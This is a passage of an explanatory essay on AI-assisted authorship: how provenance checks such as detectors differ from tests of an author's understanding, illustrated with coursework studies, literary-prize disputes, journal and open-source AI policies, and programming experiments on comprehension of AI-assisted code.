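# Checking whether an author understands AI-assisted work, and checking whether AI wrote its text

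## What a submitted text can and cannot show about its author

Essays, research papers and code changes usually arrive under a person's name. Large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can write fluent prose or working code from a short instruction, so many submissions have contained AI-written text since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) cites surveys of British undergraduates in which 88% in 2025 and 94% in 2026 reported using such tools to help with assessed work.

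Teachers, editors and software maintainers can check submitted work in two broad ways. They can look into its provenance, meaning whether the words came from a person, an AI model or both. To do this, they might ask for drafts or run a detector, which is software that estimates from the finished text whether AI wrote it. They can also test understanding by asking the named author (the person who submits the work and takes credit or responsibility for it) to explain the work, defend its choices and extend it to a new case. It is easy to run one check and draw a conclusion that only the other could support.

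### Six questions about one report

Suppose a master's student in public health hands in twelve pages on whether a free bus service raised attendance at a rural clinic. The prose is clean. A regression table, which estimates the effect of the bus with other factors held fixed, sits in the middle, and the report concludes that attendance rose by 11%. Her teacher might want to know:

1. Who wrote the words?
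2. Who had the ideas, such as comparing villages on the bus route with villages off it?
3. Who did the work of cleaning the clinic's records and running the regression?
4. Does the student understand the report?
5. Did she check it?
6. Is it correct?

For the first three questions, "yes" means that the student did it herself. She may have written every sentence but taken the ideas from a chatbot's plan. She may have thought of the comparison between villages but left the whole analysis to a coding agent, a model that writes and runs programs on its own. Or she may have run the regression herself, following her department's usual method without knowing why it suits the data. This happens to working scientists too. In *greCAPTCHA*, Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues (2026) interviewed 31 researchers after testing them on their own papers. One said, "We just know we have to use this statistical stuff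 for our results."

An author can understand an analysis without having checked it. The student may be able to follow every line but, with the deadline an hour away, never open the table that the agent sent back. Even if she does check, the result may still be wrong. She may carefully rerun the code and get the same 11%, unaware that the clinic changed how it counted visits in the month the bus started running.

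A work can also be correct when the answers to nearly all the other questions about it are no. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* reports that Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced mathematics training, obtained a proof of a conjecture left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to heise online's *Creative solution*, Price used a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro and did not know which problem he had solved. The proof is correct, but that is not evidence of how much of it Price could have defended.

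A reader who has only the text can best judge whether the work is correct, by redoing the calculations and following the argument, and doesn't need to know who the author is to do this. The text offers at best clues about who or what wrote it. It offers almost no evidence of whether the author understood or checked the work, since a model can also write "we verified these results by hand".

Even the question of whether AI wrote a text seldom has a yes-or-no answer, because the same text can count as AI text under one definition and human text under another. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, recorded people writing with AI help and gave each token (a word or piece of a word) one of three origins: human, AI, or mixed, as when a model corrects a human phrase. Somebody then has to choose what share of AI tokens makes the whole document AI text. If AI supplied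 30% of the tokens in the bus report, the report counts as AI text with a threshold of 20% but as human text with a threshold of 50%. Other definitions depend on what the writer asked the model to do, so a text still counts as human if the writer asked the model to fix the grammar, but not if they asked it for an argument.

### Four combinations of text and author

Setting aside the mixed cases, provenance and understanding give four combinations. The people in the table are invented, but none of them is far-fetched.

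| | Author understands the work | Author does not understand it |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | A maintainer who wrote a date parser ten years ago and can tell from a bug report which function is at fault | A doctoral student who typed every word of a methods section and chose the statistical test because the lab always uses it |
| AI text | A hydrologist who has a model turn her Portuguese notes into an English paper and can defend every figure in it | A contributor who pastes a bug report into a coding agent and forwards the patch unread |

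A perfect detector and a perfect test of understanding would both flag the contributor, and neither would flag the maintainer. Only the detector would flag the hydrologist, and only the test would flag the doctoral student.

People submitted work they didn't understand before the current AI models existed. Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen (2021), in *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code*, asked beginners in an open online programming course to explain the structure and execution of small programs they had just submitted. One third of them struggled. Nobody in the course had ChatGPT, so even an accurate check for AI authorship would have passed them all.

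Two students in the operating systems course that Sarne and colleagues studied at Bar-Ilan University in Israel illustrate the AI row. The course allowed students to use AI assistants, and an AI examiner then questioned each student in a typed dialogue about the code they had submitted. One student's code showed strong signs of machine generation, with the same pattern repeated across four files and no traces of development. Yet the student explained why a program can read its standard input only once, walked through a six-stage chain of commands, and scored 92. Another student, who scored 69, could not explain a "break" statement (an instruction to leave a loop) in their own script and insisted that the loop kept running. They then asked for a different question, saying they had not written that line.

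These cases are a little weaker than they look. Sarne and colleagues did not validate their judgment of style as a way to detect AI-written code, and the system concluded from the quality of the first student's answers that the student probably had written the code. The case therefore shows only that an author can understand code that looks machine-made, but that still matters a good deal to someone deciding whether to act on how a submission looks.

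### Why good writing used to count as evidence

Teachers infer a student's understanding from an essay; they don't observe it directly. In *Validity Architecture for AI Integrated Assessment (VAAI)*, Woodworth, Kharbach and Doe (2026) say this inference rested on the premise that assessors could attribute the submitted work to the student, and so the work supported a claim about the student's competence.

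The premise held for two reasons. Writing a text usually forced the author to think the subject through. Writing it well was also easier for people who already knew the subject, so good work tended to come from them. This second reason makes good writing what economists call a signal, after a 1973 model by Michael Spence. In that model, an observer can infer a hidden quality from a demanding action if the action is easier for people who have the quality. Others could in principle take the same action, but they don't find it worth the effort.

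In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured such a signal before and after AI made it easy to produce. On Freelancer.com, a marketplace for small jobs, programmers bid for work with a price and a short written proposal. Galdin and Silbert scored how closely each proposal fitted the job advertised, and used click data to measure how long the applicant had spent on it. Before language models came into wide use, tailoring a proposal one standard deviation better raised the chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, on bids that ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring was correlated with effort, and effort predicted who would finish the job, so employers had good reason to pay more for a tailored proposal. After language models came into wide use, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted successful completion. Among proposals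 written with the platform's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort on average.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the old market without the written signal. Employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures come from a model, and being able to finish a coding job is different from understanding one's own cover letter. But the mechanism applies fairly well to essays, since an essay also worked as evidence partly because it was hard to fake.

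Research papers show a similar pattern. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, a 2026 study, compared the complexity of manuscripts' prose with their peer-review outcomes. More complex writing went with better outcomes in papers written without AI, but with worse outcomes in AI-assisted papers. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) examined 69,209 articles in health informatics and found that AI-assisted writing was not simply a marker of weaker or less serious scholarship. Together, the findings suggest that neither polished prose nor AI assistance is now good evidence of a paper's quality.

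On one exercise in the Bar-Ilan course, 99.4% of the examined submissions scored 90 or more out of 100 on the automated tests, while the same students' scores for explaining their code ranged from 15 to 93. On a later exercise, Sarne and colleagues compared the explanation scores with a separate rating of the code's quality and found no detectable relation (a correlation of −0.07, where 0 means none and 1 a perfect match). The explanation scores did correlate with the students' average degree grades (0.42). No human examiner questioned the same students, so it is unclear how closely the explanation scores track understanding. Either way, the automated tests failed to distinguish between students, because nearly everyone passed.

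### What it means to understand one's own work

Naur's essay *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) is a good source for the definition of understanding as explaining, defending and extending. Naur argued that a programmer's main product is the knowledge in the programmer's head, and that the program text is secondary. He called this knowledge a "theory", borrowing the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's term for what a person must have to do something intelligently and also to explain it, answer queries about it and argue about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can do three things that go beyond any documentation. She can explain how each part of the program relates to the part of the world it deals with, and justify why each part is as it is. When somebody wants the program to do something new, she can also see how the new demand resembles what the program already does, and change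 it accordingly.

Naur's main example concerns a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a machine. Group A wrote a good one. Group B wanted to extend it to a larger language on another computer, and received the full annotated program text, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice from group A. Group B was highly motivated, but in several major cases it proposed additions that ignored what the existing structure could already do, although the documentation discussed those facilities at length. The additions would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity. Group A, which had the theory that group B lacked despite having the text, saw the problem at once and proposed simple solutions within the existing design.

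Naur meant this to apply beyond software. He wrote that having Newton's theory of mechanics takes more than knowing that force equals mass times acceleration; one must also see how the law applies to pendulums and planets, and recognize other cases like them. The student with the bus report could face the same three demands. What does the number 11 mean in terms of actual patients? Why compare with villages off the route instead of last year's attendance, which was available? If a second clinic opened halfway along the line, which way would the estimate move? The answer to the last question is not in the report, so a student could not give it from memory of the report alone.

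### Capacity to verify and coauthorship integrity

Two recent proposals turn this sort of understanding into something an institution could ask for. Payan and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University propose the concept of "capacity to verify", which is the knowledge and reasoning an author needs to critically assess the claims, methods and evidence behind their own contributions to a manuscript. It has two parts, comprehension (understanding the content and what it rests on) and justification (explaining and evaluating the choices). The restriction to one's own contributions matters in joint work, where a statistician may know nothing about the fieldwork and still fully qualify as an author.

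Payan and colleagues acknowledge the limits of showing a capacity to verify. It does not establish who did the work, because an expert who had no part in a paper may answer questions about it well, and a real contributor may stumble over questions outside their role. It also does not establish that the author checked anything, as with the student who never opened the table, or that the result is right or even honest, since a knowledgeable author can fabricate data. Capacity to verify therefore answers only the fourth of the six questions.

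Payan and colleagues also call the capacity a prerequisite for verification. That is true when authors check the work themselves, but an author can also have a statistician check the analysis without understanding it any better.

Ebrahimzadeh, Shibani and Buckingham Shum (2026), of the University of Technology Sydney, introduce "coauthorship integrity", which students violate when they submit AI-generated content they do not understand. Using AI is not itself a violation. They think the university should look for students' "epistemic ownership" of their writing, which roughly means that students know what it says and can answer for it. On its *Coauthorship Integrity* page, UTS CIC, the research centre behind the project, asks students, "Are you sure you understand your own writing?" The team has built a prototype "AI viva", named after the viva voce, the oral examination in which a candidate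 defends a thesis. The evidence for it so far consists of evaluations by educators and assessment experts, which show whether professionals find the idea sound but very little about whether the test works.

The two proposals overlap a good deal, but they differ on the doctoral student who wrote her own methods section and cannot justify the test in it. She lacks the capacity to verify that section, but she has not violated coauthorship integrity, because no AI produced the text. Strictly, then, showing that someone has violated coauthorship integrity requires evidence that AI produced the text as well as evidence that the person does not understand it, and an oral examination can supply only evidence about understanding. A teacher who wants to avoid disputes over whether AI wrote the text would do better to require understanding of the whole submission, whoever or whatever wrote it.

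Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education, thinks the Sydney proposal rests on a confusion. He asks how an author could demonstrate understanding of a text other than by paraphrasing it. This is a good objection to any test that asks only for a summary, because a student can get a summary from the text or from the model that wrote it. One reply comes from Naur's compiler story, in which Group B could presumably have restated the documentation but failed when its members had to add something. An author shows understanding by going beyond what the text says, which is why the definition includes extension.

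Only group A saw that group B's proposals were bad, and Naur held that no set of rules could have replaced that judgment. Similarly, an examiner who lacks the theory of a work, whether a person or a model, may not recognize a good answer about it.

### Validity, and how a check goes wrong

Education researchers argued in 2024 that the usual concern about AI in submitted work, cheating, matters less than validity, the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a test result. On this view, cheating damages assessment because the grade no longer shows what the student can do, and other causes of that damage deserve the same attention. Examples include an exam that a disabled student cannot take on fair terms and a rule against AI that nobody can enforce. Measures against cheating can also reduce validity. A detector, for instance, may catch a few students and leave the teacher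 falsely confident about the rest. By this reasoning, giving no credit for work when its author cannot show the ability being assessed is part of assessment and separate from punishment.

The argument fits degree courses best, because their assessments are meant to find out what a student can do. A journal editor also needs the result to be right, and honesty is a separate question, since an author can understand a paper well and still lie on its disclosure form. But for choosing and judging a check, the useful question is one of validity, meaning which conclusion the result is supposed to support. Woodworth and colleagues describe assessment as a chain of reasoning from performance to competence to decision, and point out that once a course permits AI, even accurate detection cannot establish what a result means. If the public health department allows AI, a teacher who correctly finds that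 a model wrote section three of the bus report has learned nothing about whether the student has met the standard.

Any check will also get some cases wrong. A flag means that a text or an author has failed the check. A false positive is a flag on a text or author that should have passed, such as when a detector classifies human text as AI or an examiner wrongly concludes that an author doesn't understand the work. A false negative is a missed case, such as AI text that a detector classifies as human.

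In a hypothetical oral examination scored out of 100, five authors who understand their work score 90, 80, 70, 60 and 40. Four who do not understand theirs score 65, 50, 30 and 20. If a teacher flags everyone below 55, she catches three of the four and misses the one who scored 65, a false negative rate of 25%. She also wrongly flags the author who understands but scored 40, a false positive rate of 20%. With a cutoff of 35, she wrongly flags nobody but misses two of the four. With a cutoff of 68, she catches all four but wrongly flags two of the five.

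Researchers often want a single number that does not depend on the cutoff, and they usually choose the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the chance that the test ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other. Here there are 5 × 4 = 20 ways to pair an author who understands with one who does not. The one who understands has the higher score in 17 of them, so the AUC is 17/20, or 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect test would give 1. Because the AUC is the same at all three cutoffs, the teacher cannot use it to work out how many students she will wrongly accuse at the cutoff she picks.

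Whether a detector's flag is an error depends on the question it is used to answer. A detector that labels the hydrologist's paper as AI text is correct, because AI wrote the text. But she understands the paper, so the label is a false positive if an editor takes it as a sign that she does not.

A high AUC needs the same care, because it measures only how well a test separates the two groups that the researchers compared. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) points out that a detector with a high benchmark score can separate the labels in that dataset, but may be doing so by topic, length or style of prompt. Tests of understanding have the same problem. Payan and colleagues report an AUC of 0.90 for telling researchers' answers about their own papers from their answers about unfamiliar ones. That comparison leaves out the person an editor worries about, who has put their name on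 the paper and had weeks to prepare for questions, but still does not understand it.

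## Deciding which of the two to check

Someone choosing a check should first ask what the institution will do with the result. The public health department wants to know whether its student can evaluate a bus service. A journal that receives the same report as a manuscript wants someone who can respond when a reader finds a mistake in the regression table. These needs require different evidence, and some needs require neither a provenance check nor a test of understanding.

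| What the institution needs | What it has to find out | Check that fits |
|---|---|---|
| To certify a skill | Whether the person can do what the certificate names | Questions about the work if the skill is knowledge or judgment; supervised performance if it is writing or coding |
| To hold someone responsible for claims | Who will answer for each part, and whether they can | A signed statement of responsibility, then questions to each person about their own part |
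| To credit originality | Who had the ideas and did the work | Drafts, notebooks, data records and statements of who did what |
| To enforce a rule on AI use | Whether the person used AI in a way the rule forbids | Evidence of provenance, read against the rule's own definition of AI use |
| To limit the volume of submissions | Which submissions deserve a reviewer's time | Usually neither: a cap, a size limit, or evidence that a reviewer can check quickly |

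Certifying a skill is harder when teachers don't say which skill an assignment tests, and they don't always say. Cortney Hanna-Benson, in Western University's *AI and Authorship in Assessment*, suggests that an assignment might test the quality of the product, the process of reading and drafting, or the student's ability to judge the work and defend a position. A student of French may be able to explain every subjunctive in an essay that a model wrote but be unable to write a paragraph of French herself. If the course certifies written French, the teacher should watch her write instead of questioning her about the essay, because she can answer the questions without having the skill.

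### The argument for checking understanding

Hanna-Benson proposes that teachers stop asking whether a human or an AI produced a text and instead ask whether the human can account for it. Programmers draw a similar distinction with the term "vibe coding", which means describing a program to a model and accepting the code without reading it. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition, under which code written entirely by a model is not vibe coding if the developer has reviewed, tested and understood all of it.

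Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. An institution that accepts work under someone's name needs that person to be able to answer for it.
2. A person can answer for a work only if she understands it.
3. If she understands it, she can answer for it equally well whether she or a model wrote the sentences.
4. The institution needs nothing else that depends on who wrote the sentences.

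It would follow that the institution should test understanding and leave provenance alone.

Publishers broadly accept the first premise. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023) says AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for a paper, and it holds the human authors fully responsible for any part a tool produced.

The second premise is shakier, because "answering for" a work can mean two things. COPE means liability, and a person can be liable for a paragraph she never understood. The other sense is being able to explain the work, but research journals don't expect every author to explain everything. Under *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, the authorship guidance of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), authors agree to make sure that questions about any part of the work are investigated and resolved, and they should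 know which co-author is responsible for which part. A clinician can therefore pass a question about the regression to the statistician who ran it. If a model ran it and nobody on the team understands it, she has no one to ask. A weaker version of the premise still holds, that at least one named author must understand each part, but an editor can't test this by questioning only the corresponding author.

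The third premise seems right about explaining a work. It is less certain about errors, because an author may not have read a sentence she pasted, whereas she has gone through any sentence she wrote at least once. But that is a reason to ask whether she checked the text, and knowing that a model wrote it doesn't answer that question.

Most of the objections are to the fourth premise.

### Credit for ideas learned afterwards

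Suppose Liam Price had spent a month learning, line by line, the Erdős proof he got from one prompt. He could then explain and defend it, and perhaps extend it. A number theory course could reasonably give him a good grade, but that month of study would give a prize committee no reason to credit him with the discovery.

ICMJE's criteria require an author to have contributed substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data, so learning the results later does not earn this kind of credit. The criteria are much less strict about who writes the text. An author must have drafted the work or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content, so someone who wrote none of the text can qualify. Helping with writing or editing does not by itself make anyone an author.

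The origin of a text's ideas can matter even when the origin of its wording does not. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, treat the two as separate questions. They define a document's ideas as what its author decided to say, including its claims, events and organization, and its prose as the words used to say it. In one of their four combinations of human and model sources, a person writes up a model's ideas in her own words. A check on the wording would correctly classify that text as human-written, but the result would not help an institution that wanted to reward original thinking.

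A defender of the argument can fairly reply that it was only about wording, but then a pass in an oral examination cannot settle a claim to credit. Payan and colleagues hope their exam will encourage authors to study their manuscripts, much as candidates study for a university admissions test. This would be good for accountability, but it would also make a pass weaker evidence of contribution, because more people who contributed nothing would learn enough to pass.

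An editor who suspects that someone has claimed undeserved credit does not have to investigate alone. ICMJE advises editors not to decide who qualifies as an author, and says that if the researchers cannot agree, the institution where they did the work should investigate.

### The 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize

Fiction is the clearest counterexample to the fourth premise, because in a story the wording is a large part of what the judges reward.

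The Commonwealth Foundation runs an annual prize for unpublished short fiction, and the literary magazine *Granta* has published the winning stories on its website for more than ten years. In May 2026 critics alleged that several of that year's winners had used AI. "The Serpent in the Grove", by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, received much of the attention.

The Foundation first responded by relying on the writers' word. Its director-general, Razmi Farook, said that all the shortlisted writers had stated they used no AI. Farook (2026) explained in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* that the judges did not use AI checkers because giving them unpublished fiction would raise problems of consent and artistic ownership, and because the checkers make mistakes. Until a reliable method existed, the prize would have to operate on "the principle of trust".

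*Granta* instead showed the story to the chatbot Claude and asked whether it was AI-generated, according to the magazine's publisher, Rausing (2026). Claude replied that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", though a few oddly specific passages might be a core written by a human. Rausing wrote that the judges might have given a prize to "an instance of AI plagiarism" and that perhaps nobody would ever know. The magazine kept the stories online while the Foundation investigated.

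Desai and colleagues recall that many people mocked *Granta* for this. They argue that the magazine "was not naive, but just a few months early", because the best models of late 2026 match specialized detectors. Even if they are right, the later models' accuracy is no evidence that Claude's answer in May was correct.

The Foundation then spent a month on a review. According to *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (Farook, 2026), the reviewers discussed the creative process in detail with every regional winner and examined working drafts, time-stamped documents and notes. They used no AI tools and concluded that the writers had not used AI to write the winning stories. The prize went to Nazir on 30 June (*Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*, Scroll.in, 2026).

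Nobody had doubted that Nazir understood his story, though the discussions with the winners may look like oral examinations. A writer could talk well about the imagery of a story that a model had drafted for him. His account of how he wrote it becomes useful evidence of provenance when investigators can compare it with something harder to produce afterwards, such as a dated draft. Farook's statement lists the kinds of evidence but does not describe what any of the drafts contained, so outsiders have to take the finding on trust.

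Other literary prizes faced the same question that year. According to NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026), *The Atlantic* reported that Pangram, a commercial detector, had flagged nearly all of Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza's story, which won the Caine Prize for African Writing, as AI-generated. *The Atlantic* defended its article by noting that Pangram had rated all 25 previous winners as fully human. Kundizeza denied using AI. Investigators for the prize examined his drafts and document timestamps, found that he had spent 27 hours on the story, and let the award stand. The organizers of France's Prix Goncourt also investigated and dropped Thélyson Orélien's novel from their longlist, although he too denied using AI.

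All the accused writers in NPR's account were nonwhite, and the Caine Prize's chair, Ellah Wakatama, called the accusations racist. Even if the detectors were accurate, outsiders had chosen which stories to test. Prize organizers who care how a story was written would do better to ask every finalist for drafts before announcing a winner, so that who gets investigated doesn't depend on accusations in the press.

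Rausing describes this prize as a way to find writers, and the Commonwealth Foundation's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize* page commits it to "sharing unique human stories". A model's story serves neither aim, however well the entrant understands it. Someone might object that judges should ignore where a good story came from, and a contest could run on those terms. A better objection is that writers have always had help from editors and ghostwriters, which shows that organizers need to say how much help they allow, and of what kind. The Foundation has postponed opening the 2027 prize until January so that it can review its entry rules.

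Personal testimony is a related case. A hospital that collects accounts of chronic pain wants to learn what its patients experienced. Checking whether someone understands an account can't show that it is true, because people can understand invented accounts too. The origin of the content matters more here than the origin of the wording. A patient who has a model correct the grammar of a true account does no harm, unless the model also removes details the hospital wanted.

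### Promises of human review, and reviewers' time

Peer review is another case in which understanding may not be enough. Payan and colleagues summarize the rules of conferences and publishers including ICML, CVPR and PLOS. These rules commonly bar reviewers from uploading confidential submissions to unapproved AI systems or delegating their evaluation to AI, although some venues allow limited help with language or background. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* treats manuscripts as privileged communications, which editors and reviewers should not put into a system that cannot assure confidentiality unless the authors have agreed.

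Suppose a reviewer uploads a manuscript to a public chatbot, submits the review it writes, and can defend every criticism in it. She would pass any test of understanding, but she has still shared a confidential manuscript and given the authors a chatbot's opinion instead of the human opinion the conference promised them.

One could reply that these rules restrict who makes the judgment but not who words it. I think that is true of most of them, but it makes them hard to enforce.

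A detector can give the same result for a reviewer who reached her own verdict and had a model tidy her English as for one who had a model do the whole review.

The last objection concerns reviewers' time. Daniel Stenberg, the creator of the data-transfer program curl, ended its payments for reports of security flaws after six years. According to Michels and colleagues, worthless AI-generated reports had overwhelmed the maintainers. LLVM, a project that builds compilers and related tools, calls unreviewed model output an "extractive contribution" because the sender gets design and review work out of the maintainers without having done any. LLVM's maintainers used to review almost any change, because sending one suggested that the sender might become a long-term contributor. Now they want a contribution to be worth more to the project than the time it takes to review.

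Testing understanding can make this problem worse. If a project receives 60 patches a week and a maintainer spends ten minutes questioning the contributor of each one, the questioning takes ten hours a week, before any code review. Contributors who expect questions may send fewer patches and read them before submitting, but probably only if they read the project's rules and care about them.

It is often easier to ask for evidence that a reviewer can check quickly. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* guidance tells AI tools that find a nontrivial bug to try to create a reproducer, a test that triggers the bug, and warns that maintainers may ignore a report without one. LLVM gives the example of a patch that comes with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether a compiler optimization preserves a program's meaning. A maintainer can use either as evidence of correctness without knowing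 who wrote the code or how well the sender understands it.

The argument for checking understanding therefore works best where the institution needs a knowledgeable person or someone who can explain the work. This includes much coursework, research and software, but not literary prizes, claims to a discovery, confidential peer review or overfull inboxes.

### What publishers and schools require

Existing rules often combine several of these needs, so someone enforcing one should first work out which question it answers.

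ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* tells journals to require disclosure of AI use at submission, and treats nondisclosure as possible misconduct. Authors who used AI for writing should say so in the acknowledgments, and those who used it for analysis should describe it in the methods. These rules cover provenance, but they don't forbid AI text. An introduction drafted by a model violates them only if the authors didn't disclose it, so an editor needs to read the cover letter before acting on a detector's flag.

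The conference rules that Payan and colleagues review also mix the questions. Some venues, including the machine learning conferences ICLR and ICML, hold human authors responsible for all content, and a common rule in this group forbids authors to delegate scientific reasoning to AI. An author can accept responsibility by signing a declaration, but neither her signature nor a check on the wording can show whether she delegated the reasoning, because that depends on where the ideas came from. Payan and colleagues point out that a signed declaration also provides no evidence that the author understands the work.

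Denmark has gone further towards testing understanding in schools. Its education ministry has introduced oral defences of written work in upper secondary schools, according to InternetUA's *Усний захист і повторні іспити* (2026), a Ukrainian report on how countries are responding to AI in education. Students have to explain the content, argument, method and conclusions of what they submitted. The report presents these defences as a check on both authorship and knowledge, but they are much better suited to checking knowledge, since a student can prepare to defend an essay that a model wrote. Other Danish proposals, such as more supervised writing at school and screen monitoring during exams, deal more directly with who does the writing.

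England's university regulator, the Office for Students, has called for more secure, AI-free assessment, including vivas. In *AI has universities talking about oral assessment*, Wright and Ji (2026) support teaching students to speak but warn that oral exams can favour those who have already had practice.

### What open-source projects require

The Linux kernel project uses separate measures for responsibility and provenance. A human submitter must review all AI-generated code and add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify, among other things, that they have the right to contribute the code under the project's licence. AI agents may not add this line. A second label, "Assisted-by", records that an AI tool took part.

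The second label has become less informative. It used to name the model, but in July 2026 the kernel developer Christian Brauner proposed replacing the name with "LLM", arguing that model names gave software companies free advertising and added little useful information. Corbet (2026), in *coding-assistants*, circulated the change for comment and noted that at least one maintainer was removing the labels altogether. Another developer suggested recording what the model had done, such as design, code generation or tests. The guidance now uses just "LLM", so a maintainer can learn from the label that a model helped but not how much.

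The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* lets maintainers decide whether to check a submitter's understanding. A maintainer may ask the submitter to explain a contribution in more detail, to be sure that the submitter fully understands how the code works. The maintainer may also treat the patch like any other or reject it outright.

LLVM generally expects contributors to understand what they submit. They may use any tools, but they must read and review the output before asking anyone else to, and should be able to answer questions about it during review. They must also label substantial AI-generated content, which the policy says is meant to help reviewers, not to track which parts of LLVM a model wrote. Provenance is decisive only for problems marked "good first issue", which the project keeps for newcomers to learn on. Contributors may not use AI to fix these, even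 if they understand every line of the fix.

The policy that the Rust programming language project announced in August 2026 is less absolute than the ban on "vibecoded" contributions that Michels and colleagues describe. The project's *LLM Usage Policy* allows the use of language models under certain conditions. Rudra (2026), in *AI Can No Longer Rampage Through Rust's Code Repo*, reports that contributors may submit AI-written code only under a narrow, disclosed experiment. The policy covers only the project's main code repository.

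The Rust Project's reason for restricting AI-written code also challenges the fourth premise. The project wants to keep the "shared social and technical understanding" of its code. A contributor may understand her own patch very well while the group's knowledge of the whole program declines. Naur feared the same loss when the people who hold a program's theory leave. Questioning contributors one at a time would not reveal this decline.

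The Rust Project also admits that it cannot enforce many of the policy's clauses, and tells its members that it is not their job to investigate. The Rust Project's *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (2026) explains that before August, moderators worked from unpublished rules and enforced them inconsistently. A published rule at least lets honest contributors know what the project expects, even if nobody runs a detector on their code.

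## Whether AI use predicts that the author does not understand

If people who used AI almost never understood what they submitted, an editor could skip questioning the author and rely on a detector or a disclosure form. Researchers have recently tested how close this is to the truth in several experiments, mostly with programmers.

### Looking for planted errors

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academic staff and professional developers write code and then look for errors that the experimenter had planted in it. These errors, called mutations, were small changes, such as turning a plus sign into a minus or reversing a condition, after which the program still compiled but behaved incorrectly. Someone with a good mental model of the code should quickly notice that a line no longer does what it should. An experimenter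 can plant similar errors in anybody's solution, and marking the answers takes no judgment.

The experiment used a crossover design, in which every participant works under every condition, so that researchers can compare people with themselves. The three small Java tasks were removing the last line break from a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating an invoice. Each participant solved one task alone and one with a chat model, and only read the description of the third. The order and the pairing of tasks with conditions varied between participants, so that an easy task did not always fall under the same condition. Participants did not know that their comprehension would be tested. Once both of their solutions had passed the researchers' tests, they searched each one for four planted errors, and searched a ready-made solution to the third task for five.

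| | Written alone | Written with the model | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Share of found errors spotted from memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | not applicable |

So participants checked their own code about 20% faster and found 11% more errors in it in relative terms, or 8.5 percentage points. After adjusting for task, order and skill, Oertel and colleagues estimated that participants took 32.5 seconds to find each error in self-written code, 41.6 in code written with the model and 87.2 in unseen code. The difference between the first two only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.043), and the data are compatible with a time saving of 1% to 38%.

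The much larger gap between the second and third figures suggests that people learn a good deal about code by prompting for it and integrating it. But some of that gap must come from having worked on the problem, since nobody had tried to solve the unseen task.

Looking for errors partly tests memory. A programmer may remember typing "less than" without being able to say why it is correct. Oertel and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that participants who rated their own understanding higher found errors faster.

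The model was weak by the standards of late 2026. The researchers ran Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, on their own hardware for data protection, and switched off its step-by-step reasoning to get faster replies. Given only the description of the grading task, it failed on the first attempt in all ten trials, so participants often had to step in. Oertel and colleagues think a stronger model might reduce understanding, because people would intervene less, or increase it, because the code would look more like what they expected. A decrease seems more likely, because five participants said their own mistakes while programming had shown them where to look for errors later, and a better model would have spared them those mistakes.

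### Comprehension debt

Working with the model cut the average programming time from 24 minutes 41 seconds to 14 minutes 31 seconds. Participants then took half a minute longer to search for errors, and missed more of them. Researchers call this kind of delayed drawback comprehension debt or cognitive debt. They took the metaphor from the programmer Ward Cunningham, who in 1992 compared shipping immature code to borrowing, because somebody has to fix it later.

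The term does not have a settled meaning yet. Oertel and colleagues define an individual's debt as understanding too little of a system to carry out a particular task. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) applies the idea to teams whose shared understanding of a system has eroded. Under the individual definition, people can also have this debt for code they wrote by hand and have forgotten, or inherited from a colleague, so finding it does not show that anyone used AI.

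### Average effects in other experiments

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers who were learning Trio, a Python library for programs that do other work while they wait for slow operations. Half of them, chosen at random, had access to a GPT-4o assistant that could write the full solution. The assisted group did not finish significantly faster. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI, and the assisted group scored 4.15 points lower on average, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.010). Shen and Tamkin describe the gap as 17%, though it is closer to 15% of the available marks.

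The gap was widest on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think the unaided group learned from its errors. The median participant in that group encountered three errors while coding, compared with one in the assisted group. But the quiz covered the library in general, so a participant could do badly on it and still be able to explain the few lines she had submitted.

In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe and asked them questions about their own code. Half worked with a coding agent that edited their files directly, and half with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. Averaged over four types of question, the agent users scored about 67% and the chatbot users about 84%.

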